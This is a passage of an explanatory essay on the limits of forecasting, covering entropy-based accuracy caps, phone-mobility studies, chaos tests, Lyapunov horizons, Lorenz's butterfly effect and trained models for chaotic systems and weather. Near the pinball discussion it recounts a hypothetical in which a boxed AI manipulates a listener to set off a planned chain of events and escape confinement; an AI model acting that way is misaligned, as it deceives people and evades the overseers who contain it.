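The coin data show how much this can matter. Suppose you have to forecast how many of a stranger's coin flips will land on the side they started on. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the same-side rate varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points. Over 1,000 flips, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 16 flips, and not knowing the stranger's rate adds an independent error of about the same size. Over 10,000 flips, chance gives a standard deviation of 50 flips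 and, if the stranger's rate stays constant, not knowing it gives 156. A forecaster who accounted only for chance would state a range less than a third as wide as it should be.

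## Whether data alone can show that a series is unpredictable

We can use theories of how coins, ciphers and radioactive atoms work to calculate how well anyone could forecast them. No theory that good exists for share prices or hospital admissions, so an analyst has to judge how predictable they are from past data, where it is much easier to find a pattern than to rule one out.

### Why failing to find a pattern proves little

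A short program that prints a string shows that the string has a pattern, but failing to find such a program doesn't prove that none exists. Even an exhaustive search doesn't settle the matter. You could run every program shorter than the string at once and note which ones print it. But at any moment some of the others would still be running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which programs will ever stop.

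In fact no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose that one could. Then a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a billion bits. If this longer program is itself shorter than a billion bits, it prints a string that no program so short can print, which is impossible. (If it is longer, a bigger number will do.)

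Statistical tests are easier to run because each one measures a particular kind of pattern, such as an excess of heads or a correlation between neighbouring values. A series can pass any number of them and still follow an exact rule, as the digits of π do. A trained model can detect a broader range of patterns, but it can also miss an exact rule, as the transformers did with the larger permuted congruential generators.

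A finite record cannot strictly rule out either a random or a deterministic source. A fair coin can produce any sequence of 1,000 tosses, and for any such sequence there is also a deterministic rule that produces it, such as reading it from a stored list. A run of a hundred heads makes a two-headed coin far more plausible than a fair one, but we can draw that conclusion only if we have considered two-headed coins as a possibility.

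### From entropy to a cap on accuracy

A more ambitious method tries to measure unpredictability directly. It estimates the entropy rate (the average uncertainty about the next value once the past is known) and converts it into the highest accuracy any forecaster could reach. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method and its many variants.

The first step usually relies on a compression technique by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. For each position $i$ in a series of length $t$, the analyst finds the length $\Lambda_i$ of the shortest stretch starting there that has not occurred earlier. The estimate, in bits, is

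$$\hat h = \frac{t \log_2 t}{\sum_i \Lambda_i}.$$

A million tosses of a fair coin illustrate why this works. A specific stretch of $k$ tosses starts at a given earlier position with probability $2^{-k}$, so with a million earlier positions the longest match is typically about 20 tosses, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. The average $\Lambda_i$ is then about 20 and the estimate is one bit. In a more repetitive series of the same length, the matches are longer, and an average of 22 gives an estimate of about 0.9 bits.

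The second step uses an inequality due to Robert Fano. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the likeliest next value, given some history. A forecaster who always names that value is right with probability $\pi$, and nobody with the same information can do better. Among all distributions with the same $\pi$, the most uncertain one spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other $N-1$ possible values, so the true distribution can be no more uncertain than that. The bound survives averaging over histories because the curve relating entropy to $\pi$ is concave. The best average accuracy is therefore at most the $\Pi^{\max}$ that solves

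$$h = H_2(\Pi^{\max}) + (1-\Pi^{\max})\log_2(N-1),$$

where $H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $p$.

With two possible outcomes, $\log_2(N-1)$ is zero and only the first term remains. An entropy rate $h$ of 0.9 bits then limits accuracy to about 68 per cent. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) also shows that the lowest possible error rate is at most $h/2$, so the best accuracy at 0.9 bits is between 55 and 68 per cent. The best accuracy is 68.4 per cent for a coin that lands heads 68.4 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent for a series in which every tenth value repeats the one before and a fair coin determines the rest.

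Estimating the entropy rate from match lengths is least useful where the series is nearly random. An entropy rate of 0.99 bits still allows a prediction accuracy of up to 56 per cent. With a million observations, lowering the estimate from one bit to 0.99 bits takes an increase in the average match length of only 20 to 20.2.

### How predictable are people's movements?

The best-known application is to human movement. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song et al. (2010) analysed three months of billing records for 50,000 mobile phone users, which listed the nearest tower each time someone used the phone. They turned each user's records into an hourly sequence of towers, but a typical user had no location for about 70 per cent of the hours. They therefore measured how the entropy estimate changed with the amount of missing data and extrapolated to a complete record. They checked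 the extrapolation on 100 people with hourly records and excluded the 5,000 users with the most gaps.

A user who moved at random among the usual number of towers would have an entropy of about six bits, equivalent to choosing among 64 places every hour. The typical user's entropy was 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing among fewer than two. With 0.8 bits and 64 places, Fano's formula caps prediction accuracy at 93 per cent. Nearly every user's cap was close to that, and none was below 80 per cent. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were no less predictable than people who stayed within ten.

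Song et al. also computed a lower bound. For each hour of the week, they found the tower that the person had used most, and on average the person was there 70 per cent of the time. This figure is probably too high, because they chose and tested each tower using the same few observations. Three months contain about 13 weeks, and with 70 per cent of the hours missing, each hour of the week has only about four observations.

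Later work has shown how much the 93 per cent depends on the forecasting task. *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) attributes caps above 90 per cent mostly to people staying where they are. Someone who forecasts that you will be at the same tower in an hour is usually right, even without knowing where you go when you leave. According to Xu and colleagues, one team that used GPS data raised the cap from about 90 to 93 per cent by enlarging the map squares, and lowered it by taking readings every 90 minutes instead of every five. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) finds caps that cluster around 40 per cent on Gowalla, a social network whose users recorded visits to places. Because the records list visits, staying at home for an hour does not raise the cap.

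The cap also depends on the number of possible places. Smith, Wieser and colleagues pointed out in *A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility* that nobody can reach every familiar place within one time step. Counting only the reachable places lowered the cap by 11 to 24 per cent at a resolution of about 100 metres. In the 0.8-bit example, replacing 64 places with 10 lowers the cap from 93 to 90 per cent.

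These caps also apply only to a forecaster who sees only the variables in the calculation. Xu and colleagues report that Zhang and co-authors found higher caps for people in New York and Tokyo after including context such as the time and the type of place. Bagrow and co-authors studied tweets by 927 people. Using only a user's own past tweets, they calculated a cap of about 54 per cent on the accuracy of guessing the next word. When they added tweets by the user's most frequent contacts and extrapolated to many contacts, the cap rose to 64 per cent.

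Some published caps on predictability are wrong, because forecasting models have beaten them. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) reports that recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory along the sequence, "significantly surpass" the computed maximum on records covering long periods. It attributes this to the standard calculation, which ignores correlations between distant points in a person's history. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) argues that the Lempel-Ziv entropy estimate makes the cap too low, because it converges so slowly that it is usually too high for short records or many places. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* confirmed the discrepancy with seven models on three datasets.

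The cap can also be estimated from the Bayes error rate, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve if it took the past as its input and the next value as the label. *Equivalence between Time Series Predictability and Bayes Error Rate* (2022) proves that the best accuracy equals one minus this rate, which statisticians have long had ways to estimate. On artificial sequences with known predictability, Xu and colleagues found that these estimates bracketed the true value, while the entropy method often deviated from it. This check is impossible on real data because the true value is unknown, which is why *BER-PEF* (2026) calls the methods difficult to compare.

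### Chaos or noise

An irregular series can come from chaos rather than chance. A chaotic series follows a deterministic rule under which nearly identical states quickly move apart. With the rule and a precise measurement, one can forecast the series at least a short way ahead, so several tests try to detect chaos from past data.

The BDS test, named after the economists William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman, checks whether the values are independent draws from a single distribution. The analyst chooses a small distance, then counts how often two values are within it and how often two stretches of $m$ consecutive values stay within it at every position. If $C_1$ and $C_m$ are the two proportions, independence implies that $C_m = C_1^m$. For example, if 30 per cent of pairs of single values are close, then about 9 per cent of pairs of two-value stretches should be. A clear excess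 means that what followed a similar situation in the past is some guide to what comes next. Chaos can cause this excess, but so can any other dependence or a change in the distribution halfway through the record.

In 1992 James Theiler and colleagues proposed comparing the original series with surrogate data, which are artificial series that share chosen features of the original and are otherwise random. The simplest surrogates shuffle the values. A more demanding kind breaks the series into waves of different frequencies, keeps the strength of each and randomises their timing, which preserves every linear correlation. The analyst then fits the same non-linear forecasting method to the original and to 99 surrogates, for example. If the original is the easiest of the hundred to forecast, it very probably has some structure that the surrogates lack, though a random process can also have such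 structure.

Some deterministic series would pass as pure chance on both tests. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, uses the baker's map, which moves a point around a square. Each step doubles the square's width, halves its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. The point's horizontal position $x$, between 0 and 1, doubles at each step and loses its whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step removes the first digit of $x$, which is 0 if the point was in the left half of the square and 1 if it was in the right half.

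An observer who sees only whether the point is in the left or right half of the square therefore reads the binary digits of the starting position, one per step. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, these digits have exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin, so no test of a left-right record of any length can reveal the rule. An observer who sees which quarter of the width the point is in reads two digits at a time, and so always knows which half the point will be in next.

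Better instruments add to that knowledge but never complete it. Werndl proves, for a class of systems that includes the baker's map, that an observer with any finite number of possible readings will sometimes see the same reading followed by different ones. Conversely, every random process has a deterministic equivalent, whose state is the entire infinite sequence of outcomes and whose rule moves one place along the sequence at each step. Werndl admits that this construction is a cheat, because the state already contains the future. The baker's map and the standard models of colliding balls that can also generate coin-like sequences are not cheats of this kind.

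The philosopher John Winnie preferred the deterministic description in such cases because each improvement in measurement might require a new random model, while the deterministic one would still hold. Werndl replies that the choice depends on evidence beyond the recorded data, such as what fundamental physics implies. *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (Werndl, 2011) extends the results to continuous-time processes.

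In *Chaos or Noise*, Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues propose calling a signal deterministic or random only over a stated range of resolutions. They divide the possible values into cells of width $\epsilon$ and estimate the entropy rate for smaller and smaller cells. The estimate levels off for a chaotic rule, but for noise it grows by a constant amount each time the cell width halves. With finite data, the estimate is always meaningless below some width. They compared a chaotic rule with a non-chaotic rule that had added noise of size 0.0001. At scales above 0.0001 the two were practically indistinguishable, and at scales above 1 both looked like a random walk.

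The amount of data needed can be enormous. In 1998 Pierre Gaspard and colleagues recorded about 150,000 positions of a particle moving in a liquid and concluded that the motion of the molecules was chaotic. Cencini and colleagues object that random motion and several non-chaotic systems produce the same entropy curve. They cite an estimate that it would take at least $10^{34}$ observations to tell the chaotic liquid from just one of these alternatives. They also give a formula implying that it takes at least $10^D$ observations to follow a chaotic system with $D$ dimensions over a tenfold range of scales. A century of daily share prices provides about 25,000 observations, too few for five dimensions.

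### Applying the tests to prices

Analysts have applied both the entropy method and the BDS test to financial returns. Xu and colleagues report that Paweł Fiedor found returns over very short intervals to be significantly dependent and more predictable than daily returns. Using a different entropy measure, Zhao and co-authors found that short-term movements looked more random than long-term ones. Xu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that Fiedor's method detects dependence between neighbouring values, while Zhao's measures regularity across time scales.

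Rejecting independence doesn't mean that anyone can forecast the direction of a price. Suppose that a return is plus or minus 1 per cent throughout a calm month and plus or minus 3 per cent throughout a turbulent one, and that a fair coin decides every sign. With enough data the BDS test will reject independence, because large moves tend to follow large moves. The signs still have an entropy rate of one bit per return, so past returns don't help to forecast them. Real returns partly resemble this example, since their large fluctuations also tend to come in succession.

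Tests on price levels are even easier to misread. The κ index compares a method's forecasting errors on a series with its errors on a shuffled copy, and is near 1 if shuffling makes the series much harder to forecast. The original version gave 0.875 to a random walk, whose changes nobody can forecast, because yesterday's value is a good guide to its level today and shuffling destroys that relationship. A revised version, which works on short windows, gave the random walk 0.14, General Electric 0.415 and Compaq 0.818. Those are only two stocks, and a price that happened to climb steadily during the sample would also score high.

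The Fano cap has the same problem with stock prices as with phone records. Xu and colleagues describe a study of 3,834 Chinese stocks, with prices recorded every three seconds. About 74 per cent of the stocks had an entropy below two bits, so their caps were above 70 per cent. Two forecasting models averaged about 75 per cent accuracy when the researchers recorded prices in steps of 0.01 yuan, and up to 89 per cent with steps of 0.05 yuan. Wider steps leave more prices unchanged between readings, so much of this accuracy may come from forecasting no change, which earns a trader nothing.

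### What data can establish

A successful forecast sets a lower limit on predictability. If a rule correctly calls 550 of 1,000 rises and falls, the information it uses allows an accuracy of at least 52.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This holds without a theory of why the rule works, but the forecaster must have chosen the rule before seeing the outcomes, because the best of 1,000 rules that guess at random will also be right about 55 per cent of the time. The limit applies only to the period of the test unless the series is stationary.

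Setting an upper limit on predictability requires assuming something about the patterns that nobody has checked. Suppose the process is stationary and only the last three moves of a price matter. Then there are eight possible histories, and a few thousand observations are enough to estimate how often a rise follows each one, and hence the best possible accuracy. If the last thirty moves could matter in any combination, there are more than a billion histories, and nearly all of them will never have occurred. Song et al. needed similar assumptions, and also assumed that the forecaster sees only past locations.

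Sometimes the assumption comes from outside the data and is well supported, as with Bell experiments and ciphers. For market prices, the usual assumption is that if traders could forecast a price rise, their buying would already have raised the price.

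## Deterministic systems that cannot be forecast far ahead

For chaotic systems, theory does limit how far ahead we can forecast. Even when the rule behind such a system is short, fully known and free of chance, forecasts fail after a certain time because nobody can measure the starting state exactly and the rule magnifies any error.

### How errors grow

In the baker's map, which doubles a point's horizontal position at each step, points that start at 0.2000 and 0.2001 are 0.0002 apart after one step, 0.0004 after two and about 0.1 after ten. Someone who has measured the starting position to 20 binary digits, or about one part in a million, can tell which half of the square the point will be in, left or right, for 20 steps but can only guess after that.

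In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the same behaviour in a drastically simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \quad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \quad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

Here $x$ describes how fast the fluid turns over, and its sign gives the direction. The solution circles for a while with $x$ positive, then with $x$ negative, and keeps switching after an irregular number of turns without ever repeating. Two solutions that start from nearly identical states circle together until one switches sides and the other doesn't.

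In both examples a small gap $\delta_0$ between two states grows, on average, exponentially: $\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. The rate $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a system whose motion stays within bounds is chaotic if its largest exponent is positive. The exponent is 0.69 per step for the baker's map. *Reservoir computing with large valid prediction time for the Lorenz system* (Hurley and Shaheen, 2025) gives 0.9056 per unit of time for Lorenz's equations. Researchers usually measure the length of forecasts in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda$, the average time in which the gap grows by a factor of about 2.72 (*Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, 2026).

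If $\Delta$ is the largest error a user can tolerate, the forecast is useful until $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$, which gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

When $\Delta$ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, $T$ is the forecast horizon. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the horizon by two days. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes about ten halvings, so it extends the horizon by about twenty days, and another twenty days would require another thousandfold reduction.

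The exponent is an average, so errors may grow much faster or slower over short periods. Forecasters can allow for this by following many possible starting states at once. Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, measures uncertainty by how far such states have spread around their mean.

An imperfect model shortens the horizon too. Suppose that the system multiplies errors by $L$ at each step and that the model adds a fresh error $\varepsilon$ each time. The first of these errors has the longest time to grow, the next a little less, and so on. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) adds them up and finds that after $n$ steps the total is at most about

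$$L^n\left(\delta_0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{L-1}\right).$$

If errors double at each step, a model error of 0.001 per step adds about as much to the forecast error as an initial measurement error of 0.001. For a forecaster with both, perfect measurements would halve the total error, which would extend the forecast by only one step.

Lorenz also had a general reason to expect this instability in the atmosphere. If nearly identical states always stayed close, then weather that returned near an earlier state would roughly repeat what followed, and its history would be almost periodic. It isn't, and Lorenz (1982) calls that sufficient evidence for instability. This argument doesn't establish how far ahead the weather can be forecast. The first estimates came from running simple models twice, from slightly different states, and comparing the results (Lorenz 1975).

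### When better measurements stop buying time

Under the horizon formula, a forecast can reach any lead time if the initial error is small enough. The limit is therefore practical, and it moves further out as instruments and models improve. An intrinsic limit, by contrast, is a lead time that no improvement can extend unless it removes the error entirely.

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz argued that some fluids can be predicted only for a limited time, even though their equations are deterministic. Two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two states picked at random within a finite time, and reducing the error does not lengthen that time.

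The argument depends on how fast errors spread from small whirls to larger ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, a whirl's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size. The time it takes to turn once is its size divided by its speed, so it is proportional to the two-thirds power of its size. Halving the size multiplies the time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. An error in whirls of one size spoils the forecast for whirls twice as large after roughly one turn, so errors spread faster at smaller scales.

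Suppose that forecasters observe everything except whirls half the size of the ones they care about, and that the error takes four days to climb that last stage. If they improve their instruments so that only whirls a quarter of the size escape them, they gain 2.5 days. The next halving gains 1.6 days and the one after that gains one day. The total is

$$4\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + 0.63^3 + \cdots) = \frac{4}{1-0.63} \approx 10.8 \text{ days}.$$

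The first four terms already give 9.1 days, so all later refinements together could add only 1.7.

The sum converges because each term is smaller than the last by a fixed factor, which depends on how the energy of the motion is spread across whirls of different sizes. In the example, energy falls off as the 5/3 power of the wavenumber (the number of waves per unit of distance). If it fell off as the third power, whirls of every size would take the same time to turn, each halving would extend the forecast by the same amount, and there would be no intrinsic limit to how far ahead the motion could be forecast.

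The main objection to Lorenz's model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, was that it combined the 5/3 law with equations for two-dimensional flow, to which the law does not belong. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) uses two-dimensional equations to argue for the opposite conclusion, that interactions among many whirls can make the large-scale motion more predictable. The real atmosphere roughly follows the third-power law at scales of thousands of kilometres and the 5/3 law below a few hundred, so the small scales should still make the sum converge.

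The limit is not quite absolute, because viscosity smooths out air motion below about a millimetre, and beneath that scale errors no longer grow faster as they get smaller. Each further halving of the error would again extend the forecast by a constant amount, but only about a second.

In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) conclude from the historical evidence that Lorenz used the phrase "butterfly effect" for a finite limit on how far ahead a system can be forecast, however accurate the initial observations. Most people now use it for ordinary sensitive dependence on initial conditions, under which more accurate observations can always extend the forecast.

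Lorenz's model gave a limit of slightly over two weeks for forecasting the atmosphere. An earlier computer model from the 1960s, in which errors doubled every five days, had given the same figure. That earlier limit was practical, because halving the initial error would have extended the forecast by five days.

Today's weather forecasts may fail because of errors in the large-scale picture rather than tiny disturbances such as a butterfly's wingbeat. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such errors often limit regional forecasts. Large-scale motion carries much more energy than small whirls, so a tiny percentage error in it can do as much harm as missing the whirls completely.

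### What stays forecastable after the horizon

Past the horizon, the system's long-run behaviour is still predictable. In the baker's map, a point that starts almost anywhere spends half its time in the left half of the square, although nobody can say where it will be at step 1,000. Lorenz's system also visits each region of its possible states with a fixed frequency, which a forecaster can calculate without knowing today's state.

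Researchers test a model's long-run behavior by comparing distributions of states. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) runs each trained model from 500 starting states for 50 Lyapunov times, discards the first five Lyapunov times of each run, and compares the remaining 450,000 states with the same number from an accurate solution of the equations.

A realistic simulation of a system can forecast it poorly at long lead times. If the long-run variance is 1, always forecasting the long-run average gives an expected squared error of 1. A perfectly realistic simulation that no longer tracks the real system is like an independent draw from the same distribution, so its expected squared error is 2. Forecasts from a model trained to minimise squared error should therefore approach the average at long lead times, while a model of the system's climate (its long-run statistical behaviour) should keep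 varying as much as the real system does.

Some systems don't have stable statistics either. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts point out that a system's distribution may drift unpredictably, or the system may settle into one of several kinds of behaviour depending on how it starts.

### Laplace's demon and a game of pinball

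In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. For this being, later known as Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain". Heninger and Johnson use chaos to ask whether a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power and computing resources, but still bound by physics, could come close. Exact knowledge of the present would be enough to predict the future exactly, but approximate knowledge is not enough to predict a chaotic system's distant future even roughly. Instruments have finite precision, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add further uncertainty.

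Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius $R = 2$ cm, with gaps of $L = 5$ cm between them. If the ball is off course by a small distance $db$, it strikes the disk at a point where the surface is tilted differently by an angle of at least $db/R$. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, it is off course by at least

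$$\frac{2L}{R}\,db = 5\,db.$$

If the initial error is the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, then after 12 bounces it is $5^{12}$ times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could say whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict more than 12 bounces.

Better sensors would extend the forecast only slightly. According to the horizon formula, a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre makes it possible to predict about three bounces. Atomic precision, which is a million times finer, adds about nine more.

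However, Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics forbids anything finer than an atom's width is too strong. The uncertainty principle limits the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, and a pinball weighs about 80 grams, so both its position and its velocity can in principle be known much more precisely. A rough calculation puts the limit near $10^{-17}$ metres, which extends the longest possible forecast from 12 bounces to about 22. Heat in the ball and the disks would probably spoil the forecast sooner. But the general argument still holds, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

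Readers objected more to Heninger's inference that, without prediction, nobody can plan a strategy that works consistently. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the pinball essay replied that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger had acknowledged that good players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them. The critics saw this as the way skill gets around unpredictability. Engineers confine the turbulent plasma in fusion reactors in a similar way, with fast controllers that correct each disturbance before it grows.

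The baker's map shows how small nudges can control a chaotic system. Suppose you want the point to follow a chosen path, and at every step you can measure its position to within 0.001 and nudge it by up to 0.003. After each nudge, the point is within 0.001 of the path. One step later it is at most 0.002 away, so you measure it again and nudge it back. You can repeat this indefinitely, whereas a forecast from a single measurement of the same precision would be useless after about ten steps. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter concludes more generally that anyone who can influence a chaotic system even slightly can largely control it, given enough finite precision.

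Others in that discussion replied that such control lasts only while the intervention does. Once the controller loses contact, the system drifts from its intended path within one horizon, and an opponent with a faster feedback loop can undo the nudges. This matters for some stories about dangerous AI, such as one described in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). In it, an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which sets off a long chain of events that the AI had planned. If the chain passes through chaotic systems, no amount of intelligence could plan it in advance, though an AI that could keep observing and correcting would not need to.

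The claim in the essay's title is also narrower than its opening question of whether there is much room for ability above the human level. One commenter accepted that a superintelligence would not be omniscient but still expected a great deal of room above that level. Heninger and Johnson's argument limits how accurate particular forecasts can be, and people may be far below that limit in many of them. They also leave open whether the human brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty into behaviour, though they think chaos probably makes some of what people do unpredictable.

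### How far trained models forecast chaotic systems

Researchers test learned forecasts on simulated chaotic systems because they know the true trajectory and the Lyapunov time. Reservoir computing was an early success. It feeds the data through a network with fixed random connections and trains only the final layer, which takes little more than a linear regression. *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* (2017) applied it to Lorenz's system. The forecast eventually broke down, as the theory requires, but a well-tuned network still reproduced the system's long-run behaviour and its Lyapunov exponents.

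In 2018 Jaideep Pathak and colleagues extended the method to much larger chaotic systems. *Long-term prediction of chaotic systems with recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports that such methods can forecast about five or six Lyapunov times ahead. It also reports an "arbitrarily long" horizon, achieved by occasionally feeding in new measurements of the true state. That is useful for tracking a system, but no single forecast has to extend far past the latest measurement.

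Gilpin (2023), in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, compared 24 methods on 135 simulated systems. The best methods forecast accurately for about 14 Lyapunov times on average, and a general-purpose neural network called NBEATS followed one system for about 22. A forecasting competition in 1991 had aimed for about one. Large networks with no built-in physics did best when they had plenty of data, while methods designed for dynamical systems did better when data or computing time was limited. Among the best methods, accuracy was only weakly related to the Lyapunov exponent, which suggests that they were limited mainly by how well they had learned each system's rule.

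By the horizon formula, an error that takes 14 Lyapunov times to reach full size must have started at about one part in a million. Such precision is possible because the data are simulated and noise-free. Hurley and Shaheen's reservoir computer followed Lorenz's system for even longer, more than 30 Lyapunov times. Its error grew at almost the same rate as when they ran the true equations from its first prediction, so the first few steps largely determined how far ahead it could forecast.

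They also found that standard numerical methods for solving the equations agree with one another for only 30 to 40 Lyapunov times. Computers usually store about 16 significant digits, and an error of one part in $10^{16}$ grows as large as the solution itself after about 37 Lyapunov times. Beyond that point, a forecast that matched the computed solution would only be matching one program's rounding errors.

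A model can even get an infinite score on this kind of test. *Model discovery for dynamical systems with complex-valued product units* (2026) describes a method that recovered the exact equations of three chaotic systems, including Lorenz's, in 84 per cent of trials. In those trials, the learned and true systems were indistinguishable when they started from identical coordinates. Any error in measuring the starting point would again limit how far ahead the model could forecast.

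Newer models learn from many systems in advance and then forecast an unfamiliar one from a short record, with no further training. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, gave 512 observations from each of the 135 systems to Chronos, a general time-series model that had never trained on chaotic data. It forecast up to about one Lyapunov time ahead, nearly as well as NBEATS trained on the same observations. NBEATS was among the methods that averaged 14 Lyapunov times in the earlier comparison, but here it saw only one variable at a time and the scoring was stricter. The forecast ended when the percentage error first passed 30, whereas the earlier score used the last time the error was below 50. A horizon in Lyapunov times is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test. A method that needs no training, in *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay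 for Sequential Data?* (2026), also averaged just over one Lyapunov time on these systems.

Much of Chronos's skill came from finding an earlier stretch that resembled the latest observations and repeating what followed. Zhang and Gilpin found that this preserved the overall shape of the system's motion even after the forecast had failed. However, Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, found that on Lorenz's system Chronos produced a nearly periodic loop with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.02, compared with their estimate of 0.87 for the true value. A loop can pass through the right states in the right proportions and still lack the instability that makes the system chaotic.

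DynaMix, the model the paper introduces, produced an exponent of 0.96. It has only about 10,000 parameters and learned from 34 simulated systems. On 54 unseen systems, it reproduced long-run behaviour better than the general models did and matched the best of them in forecasts ten steps ahead. On seven sets of real measurements, including temperatures, road traffic and brain recordings, it came closest to the long-run distribution in six but had the lowest forecast error in only two.

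In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a 21-million-parameter transformer on about 20,000 chaotic systems generated by altering and combining 129 known ones. On 9,300 unseen systems, Panda had smaller errors than Chronos and other pretrained models, including DynaMix, and it also worked on recordings of a double pendulum and of electronic circuits. Training on more distinct systems improved it even when the total data stayed the same. At long lead times, its forecasts drift to the average, which minimizes squared error but makes Panda a poor simulator. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026), Panda forecast a simulated food chain accurately for several cycles before failing, and Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, did worse.

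Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) compared these models again in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling* and found that only DynaMix reproduced chaotic behaviour in the long run. Two of them built DynaMix, and models tend to do best on their own team's tests.

They also explain why the long forecast horizons achieved on simulated data don't carry over to noisy systems. They ran Lorenz's system three times from the same starting state, adding a little random noise to its motion. The three runs soon separated with 1 per cent noise, and forecasts beyond one Lyapunov time were hopeless with 10 per cent. The noise acts like a model error that training cannot remove, because it arrives after the forecast has been made. They advise great care with any claim to forecast a noisy chaotic system for more than one Lyapunov time, since neither a better measurement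 of the starting state nor a better model would help much.

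## How far trained models have extended weather and earthquake forecasts

The atmosphere is a harder test for a trained model than Lorenz's equations, because nobody knows its exact state and the records of its past contain errors. Conventional, physics-based models divide the atmosphere into cells and solve the equations of air motion. The usual benchmark is the model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI weather models replace the equations with a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead, from its current state. Running the network on its own output extends the forecast by another step.

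Most of these networks learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with a physics-based model. They usually take their starting state from a physics-based system too. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI shifts the need for physics-based modelling but doesn't remove it.

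### AI models against physics-based models

Because small errors grow, weather services run an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread shows how likely different outcomes are. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's on temperatures over land in 2022, scoring each by how far its whole spread of forecasts lay from what happened. For forecasts three days ahead, the error score of Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 was 25 per cent lower than that of the ECMWF ensemble, and the score of WeatherGen, a version of the company's earlier GenCast, was 17 per cent lower.

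Part of that lead comes from comparing the AI models with raw output. Most weather services correct their ensembles statistically before issuing a forecast, and a standard correction lowered ECMWF's error by 14 per cent. WeatherNext 2 was about 13 per cent better than the corrected ensemble.

Physics-based models still forecast some quantities better than AI models do. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast wind speed near the ground much better than its AI ensemble at every lead time studied. For temperatures in the UK, *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI ensemble became more accurate than a detailed physics-based one at longer lead times. A blend of the two beat both at every lead time, which could not happen if they made the same errors. AI models also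 differ in skill. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, calls Google DeepMind's the leading model for hurricanes.

Some of the latest progress comes from new information rather than better learning. A global physics-based estimate of the current weather is 6 to 12 hours old by the time a forecaster can use it. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also takes in hourly satellite images and issues a new forecast every hour. This improves its forecasts mainly at short lead times, especially for fast-changing quantities such as rain.

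At about a month ahead, AI models have begun to rival physics-based ones, according to Beucler and colleagues. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), an experimental AI system, forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Forecasts at this range estimate things like the chance of an unusually warm week, not the weather on a particular afternoon.

### Record-breaking weather

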